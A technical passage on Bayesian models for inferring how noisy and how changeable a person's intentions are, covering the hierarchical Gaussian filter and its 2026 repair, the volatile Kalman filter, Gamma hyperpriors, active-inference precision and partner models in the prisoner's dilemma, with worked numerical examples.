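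Here x is the log-volatility, so e^x is the variance of the intention's steps. Before the observation, the agent's belief about the spot has variance v. (In the previous section, v stood for the drift variance, which is now e^x.) After the observation, the total uncertainty u is the remaining variance plus the squared distance the estimate moved. The predicted log-volatility is m. With lengths in decimetres, the cup example has v = 0.005, u = 1 and m = −6.

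The first term of J penalises values of x that predict more variance than necessary, and the last penalises values far from the prediction m. Both curves bend downwards everywhere, as a peak does. The middle term penalises values of x that predict too little variance to explain the jump. It rises in an S-shape around x = ln v (here −5.3), from −u/2v (here −100) to 0, and bends upwards at the foot of the S.

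The original formula fits its parabola at x = m and takes the precision to be minus the curvature there:

$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}w\left[w + (2w - 1)\delta\right], \qquad w = \frac{e^m}{v + e^m}, \qquad \delta = \frac{u}{v + e^m} - 1$$

For the cup, w is 0.331 and δ is 132.7. This makes the bracket −44.4 and the precision 0.5 − 7.36, or about −6.9. The point m = −6 lies at the foot of the S, so the parabola opens upwards and has a lowest point instead of a peak. The formula for the mean gives that lowest point, −9.2. If the program carried on, a 10 cm jump would lower its estimate of how changeable the person's intention is.

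Weber and colleagues acknowledged this fault when they generalised the HGF, and wrote that suitable priors prevent it in most cases. The Python library pyhgf includes a partial fix that updates the mean using the predicted precision, then updates the precision. The documented benefit is only that negative precision becomes less common. In the cup example, the mean update would raise the log-volatility from −6 to +38.

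### The 2026 repair

The repair by Mathys and colleagues starts by leaving the middle term out when it computes the precision. The other two terms always bend downwards, so the result is always positive:

$$\pi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}w(1 - w), \qquad \mu_1 = m + \frac{w\,\delta}{2\pi_1}$$

This gives a precision of 0.61 for the cup but a mean of +30, which is absurd. The slope at m is very steep and the parabola has very little curvature, so its peak lies far past the true one.

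The filter therefore looks for a peak further to the right. At a peak the slope of J is zero, and if v is very small this condition simplifies to u e^(−x) = 1 + x − m. The Lambert W function, defined as the solution W of We^W = z, solves it directly:

$$x^* = m - 1 + W\left(u\,e^{1-m}\right)$$

W(e⁷) is 5.33, so x* is −1.67. The filter fits a second parabola at x*, this time using all three terms of J. Because x* is only approximately the peak, the filter corrects it by the remaining slope divided by the curvature. The second parabola has mean μ₂ = −1.72 and precision π₂ = 2.9.

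Finally, the filter blends the two Gaussians according to how high J is at each mean:

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{J(\mu_1) - J(\mu_2)}}, \qquad \mu = (1 - b)\mu_1 + b\mu_2$$

$$\frac{1}{\pi} = \frac{1 - b}{\pi_1} + \frac{b}{\pi_2} + b(1 - b)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

This is called moment matching, because the result has the same mean and variance as a mixture of the two Gaussians. In the cup example, J is about −339 at +30 and −6 at −1.72, so b is practically 1 and the absurd first answer has almost no effect on the result.

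| Belief about log-volatility | Mean | Precision | Typical step at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | −6.0 | 0.5 | 5 mm |
| Original formula | −9.2 | −6.9 | 1 mm |
| Middle term left out, no second parabola | 30.0 | 0.6 | 327 km |
| Full repair | −1.7 | 2.9 | 4 cm |

### When the belief has two peaks

The assistant in the example was so sure of the old spot that only a change could explain the jump. If it had been less sure, the jump could also have meant that its old estimate was wrong. Mathys and colleagues plot such a case, with v = 0.05, u = 1 and m = −7. In the cup example, the assistant would have known the spot to within 2.2 cm and expected steps of 3 mm, and then its estimate would have moved 10 cm.

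J now has two peaks, which correspond to two explanations of the surprise. At the left peak, near −6.4, the person's intention is about as steady as the assistant thought, and the old estimate was off by 10 cm. At the right peak, near −2.7, the intention moves by centimetres at a time.

The original formula doesn't crash here, but its result reflects only the left peak, with a mean of −6.5 and a precision of 0.34. Numerical integration of the exact curve gives a mean of −4.7 and a precision of 0.20, with slightly more than half of the probability to the right of the dip. The repair gives a mean of −4.2 and a precision of 0.20. The original formula's error is harder to notice than a crash, and it would leave the assistant too sure that the person hadn't changed.

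The blended belief is still a single Gaussian, so it can't represent two separate possibilities. Its mean lies between the peaks and its width covers both. In this case the dip between the peaks is shallow, so the blend loses little information. When the peaks are further apart, the blend can centre on a volatility that is unlikely under either explanation. Mathys and colleagues expect strong double peaks to disappear within a few observations, but they don't measure how long that takes.

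### How far the tests go

In their first simulation, Mathys and colleagues compared the original and repaired formulas with the exact curve at 488 combinations of u/v and m. The original gave a negative precision at 31 of them. At the rest, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, was 1.34 for the original and 0.023 for the repair. The original was inaccurate only when u was more than ten times v and m fell in an unfavourable range.

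The other simulations ran both filters on the same series of 320 observations. With ordinary settings, both followed the data. With settings that let volatility itself change quickly, the original filter crashed at observation 115, while the repaired one finished. The researchers then tried 32,761 combinations of two constants, the baseline log-volatility of the tracked quantity and that of its volatility. The original filter finished with 77.3% of the combinations and the repaired one with all of them. The failures were at high values of both constants, so the original filter was most likely to fail with the settings that suit a changeable person.

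All four simulations used a two-level filter with continuous observations. The paper gives equations for larger networks but doesn't test them. It also doesn't test the filter on yes-or-no outcomes or data from people, or check its calibration. The exact curve in the first simulation is exact only under the HGF's mean-field approximation, so a close match to it doesn't show that the filter's confidence is right.

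### A simpler filter, and a criticism of the HGF

Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, had avoided the problem by changing the model. Their volatile Kalman filter (VKF) extends the Kalman filter to changing volatility. Let μ and σ be the mean and variance of the belief, q the volatility estimate, o the observation and s² the noise variance. With primes for values after the observation, the VKF computes:

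$$k = \frac{\sigma + q}{\sigma + q + s^2}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + k(o - \mu), \qquad \sigma' = (1 - k)(\sigma + q)$$

$$q' = q + \eta\left[(\mu' - \mu)^2 + \sigma + \sigma' - 2(1 - k)\sigma - q\right]$$

The first line is the ordinary Kalman filter with q as its drift variance. In the second line, the terms before the final −q give the squared step that the hidden quantity probably just took. The volatility estimate moves a fixed fraction η of the way towards this value, with η between 0 and 1. The new estimate is therefore an average of positive numbers and can't be negative. For the 10 cm jump, η = 0.1 gives a typical step of about 3 cm, close to the repaired HGF's 4 cm.

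The update is simple because Piray and Daw assume that the precision of the steps changes by random multiplication, which keeps it positive without an exponential and lets the filter update volatility without a parabola. This assumption also makes the VKF less flexible. It has exactly two levels, so it can't estimate how fast volatility itself changes, and it doesn't extend to networks in which several intentions share a source of volatility. It also treats the noise as known, a restriction that a later section examines.

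Piray and Daw generated 1,000 series of continuous observations from the HGF's own model and ran the HGF on them with the true constants. It produced a negative variance in 82 of them. In the others, its error was 21.4% higher than that of a particle filter, a slow method that comes close to exact inference by tracking 10,000 samples. The VKF's error on data from its own model was only 2.7% higher than that of the corresponding particle filter. The HGF and VKF were tested on different data, so the results show how well each approximates exact inference under its own model, not which model is better.

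Their other criticism is that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the learning rate in the binary HGF need not rise with the volatility estimate, although a learner should revise its beliefs faster when volatility is high. Across 500 simulated series in which a probability switched abruptly, the correlation between learning rate and estimated volatility averaged −0.74 in the binary HGF and about 1.00 in the binary VKF.

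The HGF's update equations explain why. After an adviser switches sides, the expected accuracy passes through 50%, where each tip adds most to the precision π₂ and so lowers the learning rate 1/π₂ most. If the predicted variance stays at 0.55, the learning rate falls from 0.52 at 88% expected accuracy to 0.48 at 50%. To cancel that fall, the volatility estimate μ₃ would have to rise by about 0.67, but in the earlier run of six misleading tips it rose by only 0.10. Higher volatility still raises the learning rate if everything else stays the same, but in practice the expected accuracy changes too.

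It isn't clear that this is a fault. A tip carries more information about log-odds when the probability is near 50%, so Bayes' rule requires some of the fall. But the particle filter that Piray and Daw ran on yes-or-no data, under the VKF's assumptions, learned faster when volatility was high. Piray and Daw make the criticism without qualification in the abstract of a manuscript version, but in the published paper they limit it to learning rates measured in log-odds. When measured in probabilities, the learning rate rises after a switch in both filters. It does so even when volatility is held constant, so the rise is not evidence that volatility is having its intended effect.

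The 2026 repair changes how the filter updates volatility but leaves the yes-or-no update as it was, so it doesn't address this criticism. The 2026 paper doesn't cite Piray and Daw.

Piray and Daw also fitted several learning models to people's choices in two tasks where the odds of reward changed. The VKF best explained the choices of 37 of 44 participants in one task and 102 of 161 in the other, ahead of the HGF in both. It therefore describes those people's learning better than the HGF does, but it may not be the better filter for a machine.

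### What exact inference would not fix

Some of these errors come from approximation, and exact inference would remove them. When Piray and Daw made a continuous hidden quantity flip between +1 and −1, the VKF's error was 22.9% higher than the particle filter's, compared with 2.7% higher on data that matched the VKF's model. With yes-or-no outcomes the gap was 5.4%, and the particle filter reacted more sharply after each switch. One likely reason is that the VKF and the HGF both update their estimate of the hidden quantity using the volatility estimate from before the surprise, and only then update the volatility. A rise in estimated volatility therefore speeds up learning only from the next observation.

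Other errors come from the model. Both filters assume that intentions drift at a speed that itself varies, so a large jump makes them predict more large steps. If the person has chosen a new place for the cup and will stick to it, the repaired HGF will be underconfident about the new spot because it predicts 4 cm steps. The VKF will be too, because its volatility estimate can fall by at most a share η at each observation. With η = 0.1, the estimate needs at least 36 more observations to return to its level before the jump. Exact inference under the same assumptions would also predict more movement. To be confident in the new spot sooner, the assistant needs a model in which people occasionally switch between otherwise stable intentions.

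Applying Bayes' rule exactly can also produce extreme overconfidence if the model is wrong, as it did for the fixed-goal agent in the ten-step example.

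## Priors on precision in active-inference models of other people

The filters in the previous section learn how fast a person's intention changes. However, the volatile Kalman filter takes the noise in the person's behaviour as given, and so does the HGF unless the designer adds a noise parent. If the given value is wrong, the agent can't detect the error. The agent can instead treat precision as an unknown with its own prior, called a hyperprior because it governs a parameter of another distribution. Active-inference models put a hyperprior on policy precision γ, and some models of other people put one on the rationality coefficient β. The strength of the hyperprior determines how fast the agent's confidence falls after a surprise.

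### The Gamma-normal model

Suppose an assistant predicts where someone will put down a cup, and its errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown precision τ. The usual hyperprior for τ is a Gamma distribution, which allows only positive values:

$$\tau \sim \text{Gamma}(a, b), \qquad E[\tau] = \frac{a}{b}$$

Here a is the shape and b the rate. After an error of size e, Bayes' rule gives another Gamma distribution, with

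$$a' = a + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad b' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2, \qquad E[\tau] = \frac{2a + 1}{2b + e^2}$$

The hyperprior therefore has the same weight as 2a earlier errors whose squares averaged b/a. Gamma(2, 2) and Gamma(20, 20) both lead the assistant to expect a precision of 1, but the first has the weight of four earlier errors and the second the weight of forty.

Now the person puts the cup down four typical errors away from the predicted spot. The expected precision falls from 1 to 2.5/10, or 0.25, under Gamma(2, 2), but only to 20.5/28, or 0.73, under Gamma(20, 20).

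The hyperprior also changes what the assistant predicts before the error. To forecast the next error, it averages over all the precisions it considers possible, and the result is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom:

$$p(e) \propto \left(1 + \frac{e^2}{2b}\right)^{-(a + 1/2)}$$

For large errors e, this distribution falls as a power of e, much more slowly than the normal distribution, which falls as exp(−e²/2). It has heavy tails because the precision may be low, in which case a large error is not unusual.

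| Belief about precision | Chance of an error of 4 or more | Expected precision after an error of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1 | 1 in 15,800 | 1 |
| Gamma(20, 20) | 1 in 3,800 | 0.73 |
| Gamma(2, 2) | 1 in 62 | 0.25 |

If the assistant is learning the spot as well as the precision, heavy tails limit how far one observation can pull its estimate. The pull is roughly the error times the expected precision after it. Under Gamma(2, 2), an error of 2 has a pull of 1.25, an error of 4 a pull of 1.0 and an error of 8 a pull of 0.59. The assistant largely ignores the biggest surprises, which is right if the person's hand slipped and wrong if they have chosen a new place for the cup. (With two unknowns, agents commonly use the same kind of approximation as the HGF, and *The anatomy of choice* introduces it with this very case.)

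The model assumes one fixed precision and does not discount old errors, so the order of the errors makes no difference and the shape a only grows. After a hundred errors of typical size, Gamma(2, 2) has become Gamma(52, 52), and an error of 4 lowers the expected precision only to 0.875. This is the same stiffness as the fixed-goal agent's, one level up. A designer can prevent it by multiplying a and b by, say, 0.9 before each update. The shape then settles at 5, and an error of 4 cuts the expected precision to 0.40 however long the record is. The HGF's noise parent serves the same purpose by letting the noise drift.

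### Policy precision

The Gamma-normal model describes how reliable observations are. Active inference puts a similar hyperprior on how decisively an agent chooses. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, give each possible plan, or policy, a prior probability that depends on its expected free energy G:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma G_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma G_j}}, \qquad \gamma \sim \text{Gamma}(1, b)$$

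G is low for plans that the agent expects to bring about outcomes it prefers or to tell it something useful. The formula is the Boltzmann model with −G in place of the value Q, and γ does the work of β. With a shape of 1, the prior mean of γ is 1/b. (In these papers the rate b is usually written β, which invites confusion, because a high rate means low precision. *Simulating Emotions* describes the effect of a higher rate as more randomness in the choice of policy.)

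In the Boltzmann model a researcher usually picks β to fit someone's behaviour. *The anatomy of choice* stresses that in active inference this sensitivity is no longer a free parameter, because the agent must infer it by minimising free energy like everything else. The inference compares two sets of probabilities. One is p, the prior above. The other, q, also takes account of F, a measure of how badly each plan explains what the agent has observed so far:

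$$q_i \propto e^{-F_i - \gamma G_i}, \qquad b' = b + \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,G_i, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{b'}$$

*Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* describes the sum, which drives expected precision, as the difference in expected free energy with and without observations. If the observations favour plans the agent expected to turn out badly, the sum is positive and γ falls.

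Suppose an agent has two plans with G of 0 and 2, and b = 1. It starts with γ = 1 and gives the better plan an 88% probability. If the observations favour the worse plan by 2 units of F, repeating the update until γ settles gives 0.52. If they favour the better plan by the same amount, γ rises only to 1.17. With two plans, γ can never rise more than about 28% above its prior mean, but it can fall much further.

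Friston and colleagues also keep the shape of the updated belief at 1, so the belief about γ never becomes narrower relative to its mean. A long run of success therefore doesn't make it harder to revise. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference* instead uses a two-parameter Gamma prior, which lets the designer choose the prior's strength as well as its mean.

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of confidence in a hierarchical model of emotional valence, which is how positive or negative a feeling is. The model's central quantity is affective charge, which *Born to act* summarises as a score of the agent's confidence in how it evaluates its policies. The agent feels good, in a technical sense, when its plans are working better than it expected.

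### Whose precision?

All of this concerns the agent's confidence in its own plans, not whether it has read someone else correctly. If every likely target lies on the left, a cursor assistant may be very confident that it should steer left, and so have a high γ, even though its belief about which target the person wants is close to even.

The agent's model of the person needs a precision for how closely that person's choices follow their goals, separate from the agent's own policy precision, γ. If the precision attributed to the person is too high, the agent becomes overconfident about their intentions, and lowering γ only makes it act more randomly on the same belief.

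Another parameter is the precision of observations, which is how clearly the agent sees what the person does. *How light reshapes the mind* (2026), which models the effects of indoor lighting, separates this from policy precision but sets both by formula instead of updating them from experience. So an agent with a precision parameter doesn't necessarily learn when to be less sure.

### Inferring a partner's character

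The agents that Albarracin and colleagues built for the repeated prisoner's dilemma do learn an attributed precision. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, an agent represents its partner by a set of particles, each a complete guess about the partner's character. Particle k has four numbers: a bias towards cooperation α, a tendency to reciprocate ρ, a precision β, and a concern for the other player λ between 0 and 1. It predicts cooperation with probability

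$$P_k(C) = s\left(\beta_k\left[\alpha_k + \rho_k f + 5\lambda_k - p - 1\right]\right)$$

where s is the logistic function from the HGF. The term f is +1 if the agent cooperated in the round before and −1 if it defected, and p is the partner's estimate of how likely the agent is to cooperate. The last three terms follow from the payoffs. Cooperating costs a selfish partner p + 1 points on average, and concern for the other player offsets that cost. For example, a particle with α = 0, ρ = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5 predicts 88% cooperation after the agent cooperates and 50% after it defects, if p is 0.5.

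After each round, the agent updates the particles' weights by Bayes' rule, with the probability that each particle gave to the partner's actual move as the likelihood. The learned prediction is the weighted average over all particles:

$$w_k \propto w_k\,P_k(\text{move}), \qquad q_{\text{learned}} = \sum_k w_k P_k(C)$$

An agent using this formula cannot tell whether a partner cooperates out of bias or concern, because the two enter only through the sum α + 5λ. A partner with α = 0 and λ = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with α = 2.5 and λ = 0. Particles with the same sum, reciprocity and precision always gain and lose weight together, so only the initial spread of particles determines how the agent divides the sum between bias and concern. In one simulation, the partner cooperated because its concern was 0.7. The agent learned to expect cooperation, but its estimate of the bias converged to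 a strongly positive value even though the partner's decision rule contained no separate bias.

The published algorithm updates the weights but not each particle's four numbers. A particle can therefore represent a partner who responds to the agent's own moves, but not one whose disposition changes after fifty rounds of cooperation. The agent can only shift weight between particles, as the fixed-goal agent shifted its odds between A and B.

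### When the particles agree and are wrong

Early in a game the weights rest on little evidence, so the agent doesn't rely on them completely. It computes a reliability score r between 0 and 1 and blends the learned prediction with a default one:

$$q = r\,q_{\text{learned}} + (1 - r)\,q_{\text{default}}$$

The quantity r measures how closely the particles agree, not whether their predictions came true, although Albarracin and colleagues sum up the design as "trust your model only when it has earned trust".

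For example, suppose the agent has two particles, one that always predicts 90% cooperation and one that always predicts 20%. The paper gives no formula for r, so this example sets it to one minus twice the weighted standard deviation of the particles' predictions. The partner cooperates ten times and then defects every time after that.

| Defections since the change | Odds of the 90% particle to the 20% particle | Learned probability of cooperation | r |
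|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 million to 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6,650 to 1 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 104 to 1 | 89% | 0.86 |
| 7 | 1.6 to 1 | 63% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1 to 5 | 32% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 to 315 | 20% | 0.92 |

After three defections in a row, the agent still expects cooperation with 90% probability and rates the reliability of this forecast at 0.98. The reliability drops only around the seventh defection, when the agent is already correcting its learned prediction. After a hundred rounds of cooperation, the same shift would take 73 defections.

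The score can also stay high when no particle is right. If the partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, the weights after twenty rounds are the same as in the last row. The agent predicts 20% cooperation with a reliability of 0.92, but the partner cooperates half the time. A larger set would probably include a particle near 50%, which would take weight from the others. The agent would then be confident that the partner has a 50% chance of cooperating on each move, although the next move is perfectly predictable. Adding particles helps only if one of them can represent the partner's pattern.

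A gate that scored recent forecasts would detect the change sooner. Over the last two cooperative rounds and the first three defections, a coin toss assigns the partner's moves a probability about 39 times higher than the learned model does. That comparison would have led the agent to distrust its particles four rounds before they began to disagree. However, a short run of accidental defections would also lower its trust in them.

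### What the agent falls back on

When reliability is low, this agent switches to another definite model, although it should become unsure. In the paper's equations, the default partner cares only about its own payoff and cooperates with probability s(−β(1 + p)), where β is now a precision that the designer assumes. This probability is always below one half. With p = 0.5, it is 18% if β = 1 and 0.2% if β = 4. The agent can therefore become more confident that a partner will defect when the particles disagree about that partner.

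The reported simulations suggest that the default forecast of cooperation had a large effect and differed between analyses. With learning switched off, an agent with concern λ cooperates with probability s(β(5λ − 1 − q)), where q is the default forecast and β is the agent's own precision. At λ = 0.2 and β = 4, this gives 50% if the agent expects defection (q = 0) and 1.8% if it expects cooperation (q = 1). Against a partner with a concern of 0.7, which almost always cooperates, the reported rate of mutual cooperation is 49.1% in one of the paper's analyses and 1.8% in another. The default forecast was most likely defection in the first analysis and cooperation in the second. A calculation elsewhere in the paper uses expected cooperation of 88.1% and 99.8%, which the printed formula for the default cannot produce.

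A safer fallback would be a wide prediction, such as 50% or the average over many kinds of partner. A wrong default loses a few points in a two-move game, but it could lead an assistant to push confidently towards whichever goal is most probable under the default model, just when the assistant has evidence that it doesn't understand the person.

### What learning about the partner changed

Learning changed the agents' behavior modestly when the partner's concern was fixed at 0.7. With the agent's own concern at 0.4, mutual cooperation rose from 46.9% to 52.8%. When both players had a concern of 0.4, learning raised it more, from 28.5% to 53.0%. Pairs that learned but had no concern for each other never settled into cooperation, and both players defected in 96% of rounds. With the same learning and a concern of 0.6, both players cooperated in 95% of rounds.

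Accurate prediction didn't protect a concerned agent either. One agent predicted an unconditional defector's moves almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning 0 points a round while the defector earned 5. Its concern for the partner was fixed, so learning couldn't reduce it. Albarracin and colleagues call this the main limitation and propose letting concern depend on what the agent infers about the partner. The accuracy of r would then matter much more, because if the agent misread a slip, the partner could lose its goodwill as well as one round's cooperation.

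The learned model was most useful against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. The agent inferred that its own cooperation would raise the partner's next cooperation rate by about 99 percentage points. Planning two moves ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47.0% to 94.7% of rounds and its average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93. Each partner in these tests followed one strategy throughout, so the results don't show how the agent's forecasts would change after a partner switched strategies.

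### Other models of other minds

The hierarchical model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which does not use active inference, puts an inverse-gamma hyperprior directly on each person's β, so 1/β follows a Gamma distribution. The hyperprior gives almost no probability to values near zero and falls slowly at high ones, so the observer initially expects fairly efficient behaviour, as infants do. The observer then learns from eight introductory trials how efficient a particular figure is. On the benchmark's subtask with an irrational figure, the model judged 96.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 50.1% to 73.8% for the neural networks. On tasks where different figures had different preferences, and where it therefore helps to keep separate estimates for each figure, the model reached 99.2%, while the networks were close to chance.

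The model also learns which objects each figure prefers and draws a new goal from those preferences at every trial, so a change of goal between trials is unlikely but always possible. If the model starts as though the figure had already chosen each of two objects once, eight choices of the blue object give a 90% forecast for blue, and one choice of the red object then lowers it to 82%. The model treats both the preferences and β as constant for each figure, so its estimates of them change more slowly as the record grows, as in the Gamma-normal model. A later section covers how a robot can use a falling β as a warning that its model doesn't fit the person.

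Active-inference models of other minds have mostly dealt with what a partner knows or intends. Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023), in *An analytical model of active inference in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had each agent track the joint state of the game, without a separate model of its opponent. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave an agent separate beliefs about its own situation, its partner's situation, the world, and what the partner believes about the world, so it can represent a partner who is mistaken. When planning, the agent predicts the partner's probable move before choosing its own.

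They tested this on a grid of nine squares, where two agents had to swap corners and the shortest route for both led through the middle. Two ordinary planners collided and stayed stuck. When one agent modelled the other, it predicted the other's move to the middle and went round. In a search for apples, the agent that modelled its partner left the one known apple to the partner and found another. These demonstrations used a partner that reliably took the efficient route. The agent has beliefs about where the partner is and what the partner thinks, but not about how consistently the partner acts on its goals, so a partner that often strayed from the efficient route would look like one with different beliefs or aims.

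*Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021) simulates agents in a kitchen based on the computer game *Overcooked*, where an agent's inferences about its partner influence its own goals. A susceptibility parameter sets the strength of that influence. It works much like a precision on the inferred intention, since a highly susceptible agent closely follows its reading of the partner. The researchers varied the parameter between simulations to create leaders and followers. An agent that learned the parameter from its own mistakes would come closer to judging how far to trust its reading of the partner.

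All of these partners are simulated. Researchers also fit active-inference models to real people, and *Code and data for "An Active Inference Model of Trust Game Behavior"* includes people's choices and software for fitting and comparing models. These fits describe how players decide, which is a different task from inferring a user's goal while helping them. Mathys and colleagues list applications of the HGF in psychiatry, neuroscience, finance and active inference, but none is a system that infers real people's goals. Someone may have built one, but the list gives no evidence on whether an HGF's confidence in a real person's goal would be calibrated.

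## Why noise and change are hard to tell apart

The Gamma-normal model in the previous section estimates how noisy a person's behaviour is, and the HGF estimates volatility, which is how fast their intention changes. An agent watching a real person usually knows neither in advance and has to learn both from the same behaviour. Noise should lower the learning rate, because each action is weaker evidence about the intention, while volatility should raise it, because old evidence goes out of date. But both make behaviour more surprising, so an agent that tracks only how surprised it is can't tell whether to raise or lower its learning rate.

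### Two people with equally variable behaviour

Suppose an assistant watches where someone puts down a cup along the edge of a table. The intended spot x drifts from one occasion to the next with variance v, and the cup lands at o, which differs from x by noise of variance s:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t, \quad e_t \sim N(0, v), \qquad o_t = x_t + n_t, \quad n_t \sim N(0, s)$$

Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, derives the statistics of the differences between consecutive observations, $d_t = o_t - o_{t-1} = e_t + n_t - n_{t-1}$:

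$$\text{Var}(d_t) = v + 2s, \qquad \text{Cov}(d_t, d_{t-1}) = -s$$

Noise makes consecutive differences between placements negatively correlated, because each error enters two of them with opposite signs. Differences further apart are uncorrelated. If the cup lands 1 cm too far left, the next placement will tend to be further right. A change in the intended spot enters only one difference, and later placements tend to stay near the new spot rather than return to the old one.

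When v and s are known, the right learning rate α is the Kalman filter's, (w + v)/(w + v + s), where w is the variance of the assistant's belief about x after the last observation. After enough observations w stops changing, and the learning rate settles at the value given by

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \alpha} = \frac{v}{s}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{q^2 + 4q} - q\right), \quad q = \frac{v}{s}$$

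How fast someone learns depends only on the ratio of the volatility v to the noise variance s that they assume. A researcher who sees only learning speed therefore can't tell whether a fast learner believes that noise is low or that volatility is high. For this reason, *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* fixes the noise variance at 1 when fitting a Kalman filter to people's choices.

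The table compares two people, with variances in cm².

| | Changeable person, steady hand | Settled person, unsteady hand |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance v | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Noise variance s | 0.1 | 1.45 |
| Variance of differences | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Correlation of consecutive differences | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Right learning rate | 0.97 | 0.23 |

The two people's cups move about equally from one occasion to the next, but the assistant should rely almost entirely on the last placement for the first person and average many placements for the second.

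If it confuses them, it becomes overconfident about the intended spot in both cases. With the changeable person's settings, it treats each of the settled person's placements as almost exact, so its 90% range for the intended spot contains that spot only 34% of the time. With the settled person's settings, its estimate lags behind the changeable person's intended spot, and the range contains the spot only 36% of the time.

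The size of the assistant's errors in forecasting visible behaviour would expose only one of these mistakes. An assistant that mistakes change for noise expects its forecasts of the next placement to have an error variance of 1.9, but the actual variance is 7.0. One that mistakes noise for change expects 3.0 and gets 2.9, so its forecasts look calibrated although its belief about the intention is badly wrong. Consecutive forecast errors would be uncorrelated with the right settings, but here their correlation is −0.47, because the assistant adjusts too much after each error and the next one tends to have the opposite sign.

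### How many observations it takes

The assistant can't tell noise from change after a single surprise if both explanations predict the same total variance. Suppose its belief about the spot has a variance of w = 0.1. One explanation of the person's behaviour has v = 2.8 and s = 0.1, and the other has these values swapped. Both predict a variance of w + v + s = 3.0 for the next placement. If the cup then lands 4 cm from the expected spot, the two explanations fit equally well, and the odds between them stay the same.

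The estimate has moved 3.9 cm under the change explanation and 0.3 cm under the noise explanation, so the next placement helps tell them apart. If the cup lands at 4 cm again, the odds shift about tenfold towards change. If it lands back at the old spot, they shift about twelvefold towards noise.

The two people in the table are extreme cases, and about twenty differences would usually be enough to tell them apart by the correlation between consecutive ones. Separating v = s from v = s/2 this way would take several hundred. However, the right learning rates for those two cases are 0.62 and 0.50, and using 0.50 when 0.62 is right raises the squared forecast error by only about 2%. The assistant doesn't need to know v and s exactly, but it must avoid a large error in their ratio.

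Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, found that large errors are common. They simulated series of 100 observations from a similar model, in which the hidden quantity also tends to return to an average value, and estimated the drift, the noise and the strength of this tendency from the data. In 29.6% of the series, using these estimates instead of the true values made the error in the hidden quantity at least 50% larger. In the problem cases they examined closely, the estimated noise was near zero, so the estimates of the hidden quantity followed the observations almost exactly. The problems were worst when noise was larger than drift, and they still occurred in series of 500 observations. They were milder for the pure random walk used in the cup example.

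Bayesian fitting didn't solve the problem either. It no longer estimated the noise as zero, but its estimates were still biased, and this was harder to notice than an estimate of zero.

### Learning both at once

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a learner that estimates both quantities as it goes along. The generative model has the same drifting quantity and noisy observations as the cup example, but v and s can now change over time. As in their volatile Kalman filter, the precision of the drift, z = 1/v, changes by random multiplication:

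$$z_t = \frac{z_{t-1}\,\varepsilon_t}{1 - \lambda_v}, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \text{Beta}\left(\frac{1 - \lambda_v}{2\lambda_v},\, \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The Beta distribution gives values between 0 and 1, and here its mean is 1 − λ_v, so the precision stays the same on average. The constant λ_v sets how quickly volatility can change. With λ_v = 0.1, volatility can fall by at most 10% per step but can rise by any amount. The noise precision 1/s follows the same rule with its own constant, λ_s.

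Exact inference is impossible in this model, so Piray and Daw use a particle filter. Each of its 100 particles is a guess about the current v and s, together with the belief about x that a Kalman filter would hold if the guess were right. At each observation, the filter:

1. moves every particle's v and s at random according to the generative model;
2. multiplies each particle's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, using a normal distribution with variance w + v + s;
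3. updates each particle's belief about x with its own learning rate.

When a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. The overall estimate and learning rate are weighted averages across the particles.

The particles preserve a dependence between v and s that simpler methods lose. If noise accounts for a surprise, volatility doesn't need to, and vice versa, which statisticians call explaining away. Piray and Daw found this effect difficult to reproduce with the kind of approximation the HGF uses, which treats beliefs about different quantities as independent. This is a reason for caution about the generalised HGF's noise parent when the agent has only one signal to learn from. Weber and colleagues demonstrated the noise parent with two cues to the same location.

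### Learners that can represent only one cause

In the main simulations, Piray and Daw combined two levels of volatility (0.5 and 1.5) with two levels of noise (1 and 3). The full model recovered both and adjusted its learning rate in the right direction. They then disabled one part at a time. The noise-blind learner held noise (s) at 2 and could learn only volatility (v), while the volatility-blind learner held v at 1 and could learn only s.

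The noise-blind learner treated extra noise as change, so it learned faster when it should have learned more slowly. The volatility-blind learner made the opposite error, treating extra change as noise and learning more slowly. The table gives the learning rates that the steady-state formula implies for the same four conditions, assuming each blind learner settles on the constant value that best predicts a long series.

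| True volatility and noise | Right rate | Noise-blind | Volatility-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5, s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| v = 1.5, s = 1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| v = 0.5, s = 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| v = 1.5, s = 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

When noise rises from 1 to 3 at low volatility, the correct learning rate falls from 0.50 to 0.33, but the noise-blind learner's rises from 0.34 to 0.47. Making the learner more flexible about volatility wouldn't fix this, because it would still treat the extra variation as change.

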